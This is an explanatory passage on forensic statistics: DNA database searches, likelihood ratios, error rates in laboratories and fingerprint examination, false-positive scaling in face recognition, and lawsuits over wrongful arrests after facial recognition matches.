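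Better DNA tests have made the prosecutor's fallacy less dangerous, but not the false positive fallacy. If the trace on the island had been a one-in-a-billion DNA profile, the prosecutor's reasoning would still have been wrong, but his conclusion would have been almost exactly right.

Defence lawyers commit a fallacy of their own when they argue that, if 100 people in a city share a profile, the suspect has a 1 in 100 chance of being the source. The National Research Council called this the defendant's fallacy, because it treats everyone with the profile as equally likely to have left the sample. That assumption is reasonable on the island, where there is no other evidence, but not if a witness has also picked the suspect out.

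### Does searching a database weaken a match?

Raymond Easton's match had a random match probability of 1 in 37 million, but the search that found him had about a 1 in 56 chance of a coincidental hit. Statisticians have disagreed about which number a court should hear, and two National Research Council committees gave different answers.

In 1992 the first committee proposed that a cold hit should serve only as a lead. The laboratory would then test further loci, and the jury would hear only about those. The 1996 committee allowed the original match into evidence but multiplied its RMP by the number of profiles searched, which divides the LR by the same number. *DNA Database Searches*, a 1999 law review article by Peter Donnelly and Richard Friedman, rejects both proposals. The 1996 adjustment comes from statistical testing, where a researcher who tests a thousand hypotheses should expect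 a few to appear true by chance. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) puts the number of convicted felons in the American database at roughly 14 million. Under the adjustment, a search of that many profiles would reduce an LR of a billion to about 71.

Anders Stockmarr arrived at nearly the same adjustment in 1999. He objected that nobody could have formed the hypothesis "this man is the source" before the search picked him out. The hypothesis available beforehand was "the source is somewhere in the database", and a single match supports it with a likelihood ratio of 1/(Np), where N is the number of profiles in the database and p is the random match probability.

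Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had already argued that a database search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger. The evidence against the defendant is that he matches and many other people do not, which leaves fewer alternative suspects. They imagine a database of everyone on earth, with no laboratory errors. If exactly one person matches, he must be the source, yet the division rule would make the match worthless because a search of everyone is certain to find somebody.

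Their other examples are closer to real cases. In one, an unreliable eyewitness identifies a man and a DNA test then matches him. In another, the database search comes first and the police find the eyewitness afterwards. The jury hears the same two pieces of evidence in both cases, so the order should not matter. If a search weakened the evidence, a defence lawyer could demand a search after any ordinary match, then argue that the failure to find anyone else had damaged the prosecution's case.

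Mortera and Dawid reconcile the two sides by including the prior odds. Suppose a million people could have left a sample, 10,000 of them are in a database, and the profile has an RMP of one in a million. A search finds one match. In Balding and Donnelly's approach, the prior odds that this man was the source are 1 to 999,999 and the LR is about a million, so the posterior odds are about even. Ruling out the other 9,999 people in the database raises them by about 1%. In Stockmarr's approach, the LR is only 100, but the prior odds that the source was somewhere in the database are 10,000 to 990,000, or 1 to 99. The posterior odds are therefore 100 to 99, also about even. The two approaches agree because Stockmarr's LR is smaller by a factor of 10,000 and his prior odds are larger by about the same factor.

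Combining one side's LR with the other side's prior gives badly wrong odds. Applying the reduced LR of 100 to prior odds of 1 to 999,999 against the man gives about 1 to 10,000, which is far too low. A juror who knows nothing about the search is probably more likely to assume even odds at the start and apply the full LR of a million, which gives a million to 1 and is far too high.

Balding and Donnelly better answer the court's question, which is about one person. They also concede that the overall case may be much weaker after a cold hit, because there may be no other evidence. The National Research Council's calculation is useful to whoever runs the database, who needs to know how many false hits to expect. Britain's database held around 3 million profiles in December 2005, according to Mortera and Dawid. At a random match probability of one in a billion, a thousand searches for people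 who were not in it would produce about three false hits.

A match can also be wrong because of laboratory error, which Balding and Donnelly explicitly set aside. Their database of everyone on earth identifies the source only if the crime-scene profile is correct. A search using the profile from the contaminated Manchester swab would have ruled out everyone except Adam Scott, who was the wrong man.

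However, an FPP of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to every comparison in a large search. If it did, a search of 3 million profiles would return 3,000 false hits every time. Most errors in reading a crime sample produce a profile that matches nobody in the database. Laboratories also tend to handle database samples and crime samples at different times, and often in different buildings, which makes mix-ups less likely. The errors that lead to a false hit are those that put DNA from someone already in the database into the evidence, as happened in Scott's and Farah Jama's cases.

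### Screening people by many weak signals

A database search normally requires a match at every locus the laboratory has read. Accepting partial matches produces many more coincidences. When Arizona's Department of Public Safety looked for partial matches in a database of 65,000 people, it found 122 pairs whose profiles matched at nine of 13 loci and 20 pairs whose profiles matched at ten. Two strangers are very unlikely to match at nine loci chosen in advance, but 65,000 people form about 2.1 billion pairs, and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13. Some of the pairs may also have been relatives.

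*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies this reasoning to systems that screen a population by behaviour. Its example is a system that checks 1,000 yes-or-no attributes for each person, such as whether they have visited places where crimes have occurred. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches on 15 or more.

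Fifteen matches may sound like overwhelming evidence. The chance of matching on 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches on five attributes on average, so 15 is only three times the normal number. Using the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, Pollanen puts the chance of reaching 15 at 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226 of them. (The exact calculation gives about 216.)

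Suppose the city also contains ten real targets and the system flags them all. A flagged person then has about a 4% chance of being a target. The likelihood ratio for a flag is roughly 4,400, which could sound conclusive if an expert quoted it without the prior odds.

These numbers depend on independence in two places. First, the model assumes that matching on one attribute doesn't change a person's chance of matching on another. This is unrealistic for places, since people who live near one crime scene often live near several. Suppose the attributes come in bundles of five that always match together, perhaps because one bus route passes five crime scenes. There are then 200 bundles, each with a 0.5% chance of matching, and three matching bundles are enough for a flag. The average person still matches on five attributes, but the system now flags about 80,000 innocent people in a million.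 Pollanen estimates that 10,000 map squares covering a city may carry only as much independent information as 64, though he describes the method as heuristic.

The second assumption is that one person's matches are independent of another's. Pollanen argues that shared events, such as a large gathering, would lead to more false alerts. This would be true if the events raised each person's chance of being flagged. Without changing those chances, the events would cause false alerts to cluster, but the average would remain 226.

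In Pollanen's main example, raising the threshold can solve the problem, but only if the attributes are close to independent. His conclusion that no threshold can prevent failure beyond a certain scale is therefore too strong for this example. With independent attributes, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would leave about one false alert per three million people, though it would also miss targets who match on fewer than 20. With the bundles of five, it would still leave about 19,000 per million, so an operator would have to test whether the attributes are close to independent.

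He has a stronger argument about systems that keep adding data without raising their match threshold. In one example, a border security system starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of matching an innocent person. It flags anyone who matches on five, and it collects 50% more attributes each year. He estimates that it would be useful for about four years, after which the average innocent traveller matches on five. That seems generous, because by the same formula the system would flag about 3,700 innocent people in a million on its first day and more than half of everyone by the end of the fourth year.

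Uneven surveillance makes false alerts even more uneven. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people under a system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by coincidence in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which the police watch more closely. The first gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300, so quadrupling the chance of a coincidental match produces about 23 times as many false alerts. He has not tested any of these predictions against a working surveillance system, because operators rarely release their data.

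Pollanen also claims to resolve the dispute over cold hits. He sides with Balding on full DNA profiles, for which he assumes an RMP of one in a trillion, so a search of a million people almost never produces a coincidental match. He sides with Stockmarr on screening by attributes, which produces hundreds of coincidental matches. The distinction is useful, but both approaches give the same posterior odds in either situation if the priors are right. Forgetting the prior odds does slight harm when coincidences are very rare and severe harm when they are common.

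### What a longer list does to a face search

Most face search algorithms compare the new image with every image on the list, one at a time. If each comparison with a different person has a small chance f of passing the decision threshold, and the list has N images, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and the approximation N × f for small f. The expected number of false candidates doubles when the list doubles in size.

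NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system on video of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff, comparing their faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the system raised seven false alerts in roughly 4,000 walks (0.17%, or about 1 in 570). Dividing that rate by the number of photographs gives a false match rate of about one in 100 million per comparison, which is small enough to appear in a DNA report.

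On one filming day, about 38,000 members of the public passed the cameras in Oxford Street. The table gives estimates of how many the system would have wrongly flagged if none were on the list.

| Images on the watch list | Chance of a false alert per person | Expected false alerts in a crowd of 38,000 | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 0.7 | Scaled down by NPL |
| 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 7 | Scaled down by NPL |
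| 180,000 | 1 in 570 | 67 | Measured |
| 12 million | 1 in 9 | 4,200 | Extrapolated with the formula |

The list in the last row is far larger than any watch list the police have used on the street, but 12 million is the size of the mugshot collection on which the leading algorithms did so well in 2023. A force can also get many false alerts from a short list if it scans enough people. Guidance from Britain's College of Policing suggests keeping the false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, and a system just inside that limit could wrongly flag nearly 38 people in a crowd of this size.

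Even the measured rate is uncertain. Only three volunteers caused the seven false alerts, and the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate. Someone who resembles a face on the list may set off the system on every walk, so repeated walks are not independent trials. An average rate can also be far from the rate for a particular group. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search stored photographs and found that, at one threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

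The scaling rule has exceptions. NIST found that a significant minority of algorithms do not work by simple one-to-one comparisons, and some of these adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the list grows. A buyer can find out whether a system does this only by testing it on lists of different sizes.

A longer list does not necessarily make each alert less trustworthy, for the same reason that a larger DNA database does not necessarily weaken a match. Suppose ten wanted people walk through the Oxford Street crowd and the system recognises nine, close to the 89% rate that NPL measured. With 18,000 images on the list and seven false alerts, slightly more than half of the alerts are right. If the police add 162,000 photographs of people who never visit London, false alerts rise to 67 and only about one alert in eight is right. But if the new names are as likely to pass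 the cameras as the old ones, true alerts also rise tenfold, and the proportion of alerts that are right stays the same. The effect of a longer list therefore depends on the prior odds that a person on it will turn up, which the police affect when they decide whom to add.

Longer lists also produce more convincing mistakes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. Vareto and colleagues searched lists of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate fell by roughly the same amount each time the list doubled. Pangelinan and colleagues found that comparison scores between different people rise as a list grows, while scores for the same person hardly change. A larger list is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, so an officer checking the results has to tell apart faces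 that are more alike.

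## How often do identification methods err, and can the rate be known?

A laboratory's false positive probability (FPP) limits how much its DNA matches can prove, but most people have little idea how large it is. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) cites a study that asked people how often forensic examiners make mistakes. The median guess for DNA was once in 10 million. Few laboratories have published records that could test this guess. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) has, and its known errors are far more frequent, although even its records do not give a reliable FPP.

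### What one laboratory recorded

The NFI's staff file a notification after any event that could spoil a result or lower its quality. Anyone may file one, and the institute promises not to blame them. Its DNA department logged 328 notifications for 66,391 analyses in 2008 and 572 for 132,456 analyses in 2012, according to Kleuskens (2015) in *Forensic Science Quality Management*. The rate stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% from 2008 to 2012, close to the 0.3% to 0.6% found in studies of medical laboratories.

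A court made the NFI release an internal analysis of these incidents to the newspaper *De Telegraaf*, which reported "hundreds of errors" in DNA work. Dutch politicians asked for an explanation. The institute now publishes its notifications every year.

The department logged 2,190 notifications from 2008 to 2012, but a notification does not necessarily mean a false match. About 700 had outside causes, were unrelated to casework, or recorded things like harmless clerical slips and suggestions for improvement. The NFI judged that 286 of the rest could have done irreparable damage, for instance because contamination had ruined a sample. In 158 of those cases, the original report mentioned the problem.

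Prosecutors are known to have received 21 wrong conclusions. Fourteen were missed matches, three were false matches, and four involved both, as can happen when someone switches two samples. So seven reports in five years are known to have contained a false match. Kloosterman (2014), in *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors*, traces 13 of the 21 errors to the last stage of the work, when somebody misinterpreted or misreported a correct laboratory result. The robots that the NFI was introducing to handle samples would probably not have prevented those 13 errors.

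Seven false matches in 472,127 analyses is a rate of about one in 67,000, which is about 150 times the public's median guess. This rate is not the FPP, because many analyses never lead to a comparison between a crime sample and the wrong person. If one analysis in ten did, the FPP would be about one in 6,700, but the NFI's tables do not give the true proportion.

The count of seven is also a minimum, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. Kloosterman, who worked at the NFI, expects that a significant number of wrong conclusions about the source of DNA will never be discovered.

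The number of recorded errors also depends on how hard a laboratory looks for them, and a laboratory that kept no error records would appear to have made none. The NFI recorded 72 contaminations in 2010 and 158 in 2011. Kleuskens lists several possible reasons for the rise, including a more sensitive DNA test, introduced in 2011, and a growing database of staff and police profiles that helps the laboratory recognise stray DNA.

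### Tests with known answers

Errors in casework are hard to count because usually nobody knows for certain who left a sample. Proficiency tests use samples whose source the organisers know, so they can count the errors. The most realistic tests are blind, meaning the sample looks like ordinary casework and the analyst has no reason to take extra care.

In 1992, the US National Research Council called for laboratories to measure their error rates with blind tests and disclose them to juries. Its report put the rate of false positives in DNA proficiency tests at about 2%, according to Karas (2026) in *Reliability and Error Rates in Forensic Techniques*. At that rate, no DNA match could have a likelihood ratio above 50.

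A second committee softened this position in 1996. It still favoured regular proficiency tests, but argued that a laboratory's past results could not show whether the laboratory had made a mistake in the case before the court. It put more weight on saving part of each sample so that another laboratory could repeat the test. Retesting the original evidence cleared Timothy Durham and Adam Scott. But retesting works only if some evidence remains and somebody requests it, and it cannot detect contamination from before the sample was divided.

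Modern proficiency tests are often too easy to show how often analysts err in real cases. Butler and colleagues found that most use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. An analyst who passes may still struggle with faint traces from three or four people, which are common in casework. Many laboratories now interpret mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates a likelihood ratio by weighing the possible combinations of profiles. A commercial provider began to offer a proficiency test for this kind of analysis only in 2022.

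Butler and colleagues set out to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation using public data. They concluded that outsiders cannot do this because the validation studies that laboratories have made public leave out too much about the samples and methods. Several laboratories invited the team to inspect their data in private, but the team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

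More data would not have solved the whole problem, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. Butler and colleagues recommend that anyone judging a particular result should see how the same method performed on known samples of similar complexity. They do not conclude that mixture evidence is unreliable.

### One fingerprint study, several error rates

Researchers can disagree about an error rate even when they know all the right answers. In 2014 the Miami-Dade Police Department published a large test of fingerprint examiners, which *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann, 2018) later reanalysed. The police collected 80 prints of varying difficulty, like those found at crime scenes. Each of the 109 participants received 40 of them, and 88 also completed a second packet of 20. They compared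 each usable print with the prints of three people and reported an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The true source was one of the three people for 56 of the 80 prints, but not for the other 24.

The examiners made 4,536 decisions, of which 42 were wrong identifications. These results have produced at least six error rates.

| Errors counted | Decisions counted | Error rate | Who calculated it |
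|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 995: definite decisions with the source absent, plus the 39 errors made with the source present | 4.2% | Miami-Dade police |
| All 42 | 1,398: the same, plus inconclusive decisions with the source absent | 3.0% | Miami-Dade police |
| All 42 | 3,687: all definite decisions | 1.1% | A US committee on fingerprint standards |
| All 42 | 4,536: all decisions | 0.9% | Ausdemore and colleagues, as an alternative |
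| The 7 that named the wrong person | 4,536: all decisions | 0.2% | Ausdemore and colleagues |
| The 3 that named the wrong person with the source absent | 1,359: all decisions with the source absent | 0.2% | Ausdemore and colleagues |

The two highest rates are based on a mistake. Examiners made 39 of the 42 errors when the true source was present, but the police counted those errors without counting the other 3,138 decisions from that part of the test. Ausdemore and colleagues simulated the study and found that a true error rate of 3% would have produced 109 to 157 wrong identifications. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, relied on the 4.2% figure in 2016. After allowing for sampling error, it warned that false positives might occur as often as once in 18 cases.

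The larger problem is what counts as an error. In 35 of the 42 cases, the examiner named the right person but the wrong finger. Some of these may have been clerical slips, and none would have implicated a stranger. (An examiner who can write down the wrong finger can presumably also write down the wrong name, so they are not entirely reassuring.)

For an innocent suspect, the relevant error rate is how often examiners name someone when the true source is absent. Examiners did this three times in 1,359 decisions, or about once in 450. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few errors, and Ausdemore and colleagues put the upper limit of the rate at 0.6%.

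The error rate in the study may also differ from the rate in casework. When the source was absent, examiners called 30% of comparisons inconclusive, compared with 14% when the source was present. If examiners are more cautious when they know they are being tested, they will make fewer false identifications than in casework. On the other hand, a second examiner often checks identifications in casework, and these figures leave out the part of the study that tested such checks.

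Other studies give broadly similar results. Ulery and colleagues found a false positive rate of 0.1% in a 2011 experiment, and Karas cites a test of 37 experts in which the rate was 0.68%.

### Is an average error rate any use in a particular case?

PCAST renewed the National Research Council's 1992 demand for testing. Its members called empirical tests "an absolute requirement" for any method that depends on an examiner's judgement, and they wanted jurors to hear the resulting error rates. For firearms examiners, who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns, they found only one properly designed study, with an error rate of one in 66. Karas cites a newer study of 173 examiners, with false positive rates of 0.65% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases.

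The FBI and the National District Attorneys Association replied that PCAST had ignored much published research. The association's president also argued that forensic methods did not have to meet scientific standards, since they rest partly on technical and specialised knowledge. This is a weak defence, because a juror still needs to know how often the method is wrong. Koehler points out that courts have often admitted forensic methods because earlier courts did, which is not evidence that the methods work.

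Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), a group of statisticians and forensic scientists, had a better objection. In *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, they agreed that examiners should not claim certainty, but objected to declaring an identification and then quoting an average error rate, because such a rate gives a clear print and a smudged one the same weight. They would prefer examiners to report a likelihood ratio (LR) for each comparison and to calibrate these LRs using pairs of known origin. A good method should give high LRs when two samples share a source and low ones when they do not. Strong support for a false identification would then count as more misleading than slight support, whereas a simple error rate counts either as one mistake.

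This makes better use of test results than an average does, but it needs the same kind of test. It may also miss errors that happen before the comparison, such as a switched vial, which could mislead even an examiner who is perfectly calibrated on clean pairs of samples.

The NFI's researchers make a similar objection to using their own figures in court. In *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis*, Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak (2014) call their average rates "irrelevant in the context of a particular case". If a court asks, or if there are signs that something went wrong, they think it should instead be told the probability of an undetected error in that case, separately from the random match probability. Adam Scott's case supports this view, because the two warnings that the laboratory missed showed that the risk of contamination in his batch was much higher than the laboratory's average.

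Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, who derived the formula that combines the probabilities of coincidence and error, had answered this objection in 2003. Kloosterman repeats their point that not knowing the true error rate is an important source of uncertainty about DNA evidence. Jurors who hear no error rate will probably assume something like one in 10 million.

An average error rate is a reasonable starting point for judging a single case, but details such as a failed control should then raise or lower the estimate. The most obvious basis for that estimate is how often similar laboratories have erred in similar conditions. The critics' argument therefore supports calculating more detailed error rates rather than doing without them.

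### False matches in face searches

Detailed error rates are easier to obtain for machines than for people, because a computer can make millions of comparisons with known answers. NIST measures false positives in face searches by searching a gallery of stored photographs for people it knows are absent. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of these searches that return anyone who scores at or above the decision threshold.

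ROC, a face recognition company, explains that NIST's headline ranking sets the false positive rate at 0.003 for every algorithm, or three in every 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the gallery. The ranking then compares how often each algorithm misses someone who is. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of people when the false positive rate was one in 1,000. Both false positive rates were chosen, so they do not show how low each algorithm's rate is, and they apply to NIST's photographs and gallery. A police force using the same algorithm may get a very different rate.

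In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, says a search will succeed every time, apart from exceptions such as twins, if certain conditions hold. The algorithm must be a recent, leading one, the stored photograph must not be too old, and the image must be unmanipulated and reasonably clear. The person must also be in the database, but police often do not know whether that is the case.

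Poor image quality can also lead to false matches. Grother shows that tiny images, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between different people. In his data, turning the head away from the camera increases both false matches and missed ones. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the low error rates of the time to mostly excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present. In a test that NIST (2019) reported, for at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide.

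Algorithms have improved greatly since then, and an error rate applies only to the version tested. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon using old and new software. One algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a similarity score that nearly half of comparisons between different people would reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million such comparisons would reach.

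The test data also limit how low a false match rate anyone can measure. Some of the highest similarity scores between NIST mugshots labeled as different people come from one person filed under two identities, and others come from twins and siblings. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population, so a system that never confused unrelated people would still make some false matches.

Error rates often differ more between demographic groups than between leading products. In a 2025 comparison, NIST searched for about 858,000 good-quality application photographs in a gallery of 728,000 lower-quality border photographs. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another algorithm's rate for any group was at most three times its rate for East European women.

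The makeup of the gallery explains a small part of the 200-fold gap. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of matching a stranger from her own group. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, the gap per comparison is still about 60-fold. In another of NIST's examples, West African women had a false positive rate 19 times that of East European women, although the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women. The same adjustment widens that gap to nearer 50-fold. NIST warns that its search results do not carry over to other galleries.

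One-to-one tests remove the effect of the gallery. Grother gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold, comparing pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The algorithm wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Better photographs would not necessarily close this gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, even in pristine images, and that an algorithm may distinguish a group's faces poorly if its training data contained too few of them. An overall error rate can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong for the person the police have stopped. Critics make the same objection to average rates in forensic science. In face recognition, however, a tester with enough photographs can measure each group's rate separately.

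Military target recognition has no comparable public test. NIST's biometric evaluations cover faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and tattoos, and armed forces seldom publish how often their software misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle, or under what conditions they tested it. A published accuracy figure would be of little use without the false positive rate, which is the share of non-targets that the software wrongly labels as targets. Software that nominates people because of their behaviour would be difficult to test well, because the testers would need an independent way of knowing who was a combatant, and a strike may leave nobody alive who could tell them.

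## What has gone wrong when automated identifications were acted on?

Tests on labelled photographs can measure how often a face search returns the wrong person, but not what the police do next. Most of the detail about police conduct comes from lawsuits by people arrested after a false match, so much of it is the plaintiffs' account, which the defendants often dispute. For weapons, the main sources are military inquiries and press investigations.

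### A photograph on a fake ID

Bank cameras filmed a woman suspected of stealing from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. She had used a fake identity card, and an investigator in nearby West Fargo ran its photograph through face recognition software. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which summarises the complaint in her lawsuit.

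West Fargo passed the lead to detectives in Fargo, who wrongly assumed that the search had also used the bank footage. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted the mistake at a press conference in March. He pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that a person who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person pictured on it.

The software's match may even have been correct. If the card carried a photograph of Lipps, the error was to treat that photograph as a picture of the thief, since a person's photograph can turn up in a place the person has never been. In forensic terms, a source-level claim about a photograph was treated as an offence-level claim about a person. Similarly, Lukis Anderson was charged with murder because his DNA was found on a dead man's fingernails.

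Police arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent more than five months in custody. A Tennessee jail held her for part of that time over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, so the match may not account for all of it. North Dakota then set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that her bank records finally cleared her, because they placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve, after she had lost her home and her car.

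Lipps alleges that the Fargo detective who requested the warrant did not investigate properly, and that the woman in the footage had a different build, features and tattoos. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city. Zibolski did not send the bank footage to the state's face recognition service until March 2026, three months after Lipps's release. Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

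### "A 93% match"

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon sued in June 2026. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives his account of how the police came to arrest him, so most of what follows is allegation.

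An officer used his phone to photograph security footage playing on the restaurant's computer screen. The man's face was turned from the camera and partly in shadow. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these pictures, or others of similarly poor quality, through FACES, a search system with more than 38 million mugshots and driving licence photographs. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that a sergeant had reported "a 93% match on facial features" between the man and Dillon.

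The 93% figure was a comparison score. To judge how strongly it supported the identification, O'Connell needed to know how often the top candidate among 38 million strangers scores 93% or more against a picture that bad. If this happens in most searches for someone who is not in the database, the score was almost no evidence that the top candidate was the person in the picture. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

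O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell then requested a search of licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. This is only mild evidence of innocence, since a visitor might come in another car. The restaurant's manager also knew the suspect as a regular customer, which was harder to explain if the suspect was Dillon. A judge signed the warrant application, which left out the phone call, the plate search and the manager's remark.

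O'Connell allegedly failed to make other checks. The man seems to have ordered through an app, so McDonald's may have had his phone number or payment details. Earlier footage of a regular customer might have included a better view of his face. No officer showed the girl a photograph of Dillon. O'Connell had time for these checks, because the file lay untouched for six months before he applied for the warrant.

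The application also included an identification by the manager. An officer had shown her six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" the man was Dillon. The ACLU argues that this repeated the software's error. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the police had picked the other five faces because they resembled Dillon, so he was likely to look the most like the man she remembered.

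A lineup identification is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect who merely fits the general description 10% of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 6. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the LR falls to 1.2, and the lineup adds almost nothing to the original match. The first retest in Adam Scott's case had the same weakness.

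Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors pursued him for months before dropping the charges. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he was later cleared. O'Connell had much of the evidence in Dillon's favour before the arrest.

The same sheriff's office was involved in the arrest of Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina. A man in Jacksonville had bought a stolen car from a seller with a fake Georgia ID. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy used face recognition on surveillance video and the ID, and matched them to Richardson "with 85 percent accuracy". A single comparison produces only a score, because accuracy is measured over many cases. The ACLU says a photo lineup followed in this case too.

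The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that, according to Richardson's attorney, records showed Richardson at work hundreds of miles away. He spent more than 50 days in jail according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), or nearly three months according to the ACLU. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man caught up in a Jacksonville investigation, a 38-year-old father called "Nick". The case cost him $45,000, and a court temporarily kept him apart from his daughter.

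A low confidence score does not reliably stop people from acting on a match. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used FACES, a facial recognition system, to search a poor photograph of a person who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The system gave Willie Allen Lynch a low confidence rating, according to the ACLU, but an analyst still sent his photograph and criminal record to officers as the likely culprit's. Lynch maintains that the match was false. The courts did not give him enough information about the search to test that claim, so it has not been established that he was misidentified.

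### When a match is supposed to be only a lead

Police departments often have rules that treat a face match as a lead, not an identification. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule. Alain Vizcay Osorio says that the police in Florence, Kentucky, who arrested him over a fraudulent cheque, had one too. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Banks normally record the time of a transaction, so the police could probably have checked his whereabouts before arresting him. Osorio alleges that the detective relied on the match alone. The detective denies wrongdoing, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's suit to continue.

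In a similar suit in Reno, Nevada, the arresting officer testified that the match needed corroboration and had none, according to the plaintiff's amended complaint, which is quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

British police also treat matches as intelligence rather than fact, and in Alvi Choudhury's case they added a human check. On 8 January 2026 officers arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that software had matched him to security footage. The national system runs about 25,000 searches a month against around 19 million mugshots. Thames Valley Police says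 its investigating officers then judged for themselves that he looked like the suspect.

Choudhury says the only resemblance was curly hair. He says the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered the arresting officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he waited in a cell for Thames Valley officers to question him. When they arrived, he says, they told him they already knew from the pictures that he was the wrong man. If so, officers from the same force had compared the same two faces and disagreed. He went home at 2 am, after nearly ten hours.

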